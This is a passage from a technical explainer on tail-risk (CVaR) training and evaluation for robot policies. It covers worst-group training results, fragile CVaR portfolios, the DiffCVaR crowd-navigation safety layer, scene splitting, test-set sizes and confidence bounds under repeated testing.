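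Zhang and colleagues also tested the robot in types of scenes absent from its training, such as shops and hospitals. Its mean cost there was 1.0, but its success rate was 39%. In a separate test, they observed that the robot often moves little when it cannot find a way to do its task, which may explain part of the low cost. Still, FLaRe, which was trained only for task success, had a similar success rate in these scenes (37%) and a mean cost of 10.5, so the benefit of safety training carried over, at least on average.

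### Worst-case training on new data

Sagawa and colleagues compared average and worst-group objectives under more controlled conditions, using image classifiers. One task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The table shows each network's accuracy on its worst group.

| Regularization | Training objective | Worst group, training photos | Worst group, new photos |
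|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Standard | Worst group | 100% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | Average | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty on weights | Worst group | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Average | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Early stopping | Worst group | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With standard regularization, networks trained on the two objectives overfitted equally, so worst-group training neither caused the overfitting nor prevented it. With stronger regularization, the networks could no longer fit every photo, and the objective determined which errors remained. Without the worst-group objective, regularization lowered worst-group accuracy even further.

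In a bird-recognition task, worst-group training also did better under standard regularization, with 76.9% against 60.0%. These networks were trained on fixed photos with known groups, whereas a robot's policy changes its own data, so the results apply to robots only by analogy.

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) compared CVaR training with average training on small regression and classification models. On the classification test sets, its CVaR method was about as accurate as average training and had a much better CVaR at α = 0.01. A simpler method that trained only on the worst examples also improved CVaR, but its accuracy was poor because it gave nearly equal probability to every answer. Those near-equal probabilities lowered its worst losses, much as a robot can lower its losses by standing still. This is a different failure from memorizing examples.

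### Small tails in finance

The clearest example of instability comes from choosing portfolios. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* cites an earlier finding by Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn that CVaR-optimized portfolios are fragile even when returns are independent and Gaussian. It then describes a similar experiment with ten stocks and 250 simulated days. With α = 0.05, each CVaR estimate depended on only the worst 5% of days, or 12.5 days. Among portfolios with a true daily return of 0.1%, the true CVaR ranged from 1.3% to 4%.

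With Gaussian returns, minimizing variance leads to the same ideal portfolio as minimizing CVaR, but the variance estimate uses all 250 days. In the paper's simulations, the variance method came closer to the ideal on average, and its results varied less. Since both methods had the same goal, the CVaR method's extra instability came from estimating the tail with so few days.

The hedging policies in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* performed about as well on new price paths when trained with 50 paths in the tail as with 400. But their only inputs were the price, the time left and their current holding, and training randomly switched off half the network's units. Both made it hard for the policies to identify individual paths, whereas a robot's camera images may identify a flat immediately. The paper also includes no policy trained on mean loss for comparison.

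### A CVaR safety layer in a crowd

In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that a robot using CVaR performed well in crowds denser than those it had trained in. The robot crosses a 12-meter-wide square among moving obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Method | 20 obstacles, as in training | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
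| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8% | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, with a safety filter added afterward | 35.0% | 51.8% | 41.8% |
| CVaR controller with a fixed risk level | 45.4% | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| DiffCVaR | 2.6% | 7.8% | 3.2% |

DiffCVaR's collision rate tripled with 30 obstacles but was still far below the other methods' rates. The robot became much slower, taking about 16 seconds per successful trip, compared with 6 seconds for ordinary reinforcement learning.

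The policy is trained on ordinary expected return, with a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for a collision, so this benefit cannot come from a tail-risk objective. CVaR appears only in a safety layer between the policy and the motors. At each step, the layer changes the proposed action as little as possible while limiting the tail risk from each of the three nearest obstacles. The policy trains together with this layer and learns how much risk to accept from each obstacle and how much extra distance to keep. The layer also runs after training, so it can react to crowds that were not in the policy's training.

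In an ablation with 20 obstacles, the robot collided in 19.6% of episodes without the safety layer, 14.4% with a layer whose settings were fixed, and 2.6% with a layer that learned both the risk levels and the distances. The ordinary baseline collided in 41.8%. The drop from 41.8% to 19.6%, which is more than half of the total improvement, seems to come from a network that represents the crowd as a graph.

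Wang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with 30 obstacles, so each part's contribution may differ there. Their simulator also gave the layer the correct probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate. The result supports keeping a safety layer active in new scenes, but it can't show whether a CVaR-trained policy would overfit.

### Keeping scenes apart

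Using separate scenes for training, selection and the final test guards against memorization and lucky selection, but a random split can still put near-copies of a flat in more than one set. Splitting by family prevents this by holding out, for example, every scene that shares a floor plan, or every shop. The color results suggest holding out some materials and objects too. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The held-out target speeds in its running tasks come from the same range as those in training, while its other tasks differ from training in structure, which the paper considers harder.

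Reporting results by family also reveals differences that are lost in an average. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on new scene types, the mean cost was 2.3 in shops and 0.4 in a group that included hospitals and kitchens. Even 500 test scenes provide little evidence about performance in a sixth family if they come from only five.

Generating a new scene for every training episode leaves no fixed set of scenes for a policy to memorize, but it does not protect against gaps in the generator. For example, a robot will not learn to look for glass doors if none of the generated homes has one, however many homes it trains in.

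### Making memorization harder

Which regularization works best depends on the model. Early stopping helped Sagawa and colleagues' text classifier, but a stronger weight penalty did not. In Kenton and colleagues' CoinRun tests, agents trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did worse than ordinary agents. A developer therefore has to train policies with each option and compare their CVaR on the selection scenes.

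Small groups may need extra protection against overfitting. In the bird task, even with a strong weight penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new photos than on training photos, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a margin to each group's training loss, proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the group. If the same method were applied to scenes, a family with 25 training flats would get twice the margin of a family with 100, so training would put more emphasis on the smaller family.

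The portfolio paper's remedy is to rule out choices whose CVaR estimate has a high variance. This biases the choice, but in the paper's simulations it brought portfolios closer to the ideal on average. A robot developer could similarly rank checkpoints by CVaR plus its standard error, so that a low CVaR from a few lucky episodes counts for less.

### Fifty scenes in the tail

An evaluation needs k/α test scenes to leave k in the tail, so 50 tail scenes require 500 test scenes at α = 0.1 and 5,000 at α = 0.01. The table gives the relative standard error of CVaR at those sizes, for exponential costs and for the heavier-tailed distribution used earlier.

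| Tail fraction α | Test scenes | Error, exponential costs | Error, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 4% | 11% |

Each episode must come from a different scene, because ten runs in each of 50 flats would give 500 episodes but perhaps only five flats in the tail. Zhang and colleagues tested object-finding in 200 scenes, so the tail contains 20 scenes at α = 0.1 and two at α = 0.01. A test with 5,000 episodes would take up to 3 million steps, a fifth of the 15 million used to train the robot for that task.

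With the larger test, the evaluator can also report CVaR at a second, smaller α, which protects against tuning to a single tail fraction. Suppose a policy's cost is 250 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest. Its CVaR is 25 at α = 0.1, exactly on budget, but 250 at α = 0.01. CVaR never falls as α shrinks, so the evaluator should set a separate limit for the second α in advance.

A set of extreme scenes can serve a similar purpose. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, a policy trained on the plain tail average and one trained with a fitted tail curve looked almost identical on 100,000 ordinary price paths. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the mean loss was 17.5 for the first policy and 10.0 for the second. The paper defined "extreme" by the option's payout, not by either policy's losses. Someone evaluating a robot could likewise choose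 scenes by clutter or number of hazards, so that the set does not favor a policy whose failures were used to build it.

### Confidence bounds and repeated tests

A confidence bound protects against passing a policy because its test happened to contain few bad scenes. With many scenes, the CVaR estimate approximately follows a bell curve, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is the estimate plus 1.64 standard errors. With 500 scenes, α = 0.1 and a budget of 25, the measured CVaR must be at most about 22.8 to pass for exponential costs, or 20.5 for the heavier tail. The approximation can fail if the worst outcomes are so rare that the test contains none of them.

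The bound from Mhammedi and colleagues covers that case, but it requires many more test scenes. Suppose the maximum cost is 1,000 and the developer fixed the policy before the test. At α = 0.1 and 90% confidence, a measured CVaR of 10 on 500 scenes guarantees only that the true CVaR is below about 690. With 65,000 scenes, the upper limit falls to 22.5, which meets a budget of 25.

Reusing the test set weakens even that guarantee. If the developer prepares ten policies before testing and keeps the one with the best test score, the bound's complexity term grows by ln 10. A measured CVaR of 10 on 65,000 scenes then gives a bound of 25.6, which is just over budget.

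The damage is greater when the developer studies the failures, retrains and returns to the same scenes, because the later policies depend on the test. An evaluator can limit this by reporting only whether each policy passed. If the developer's response to each result is fixed in advance, ten rounds can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different policies. The complexity term then grows by at most ln 1,023, and the guarantee rises to 31.5. Exact scores or videos of the failures would allow far more possible policies. When a generator can easily supply new scenes, it is simpler to draw a fresh test set for each final decision and move the old one into training.
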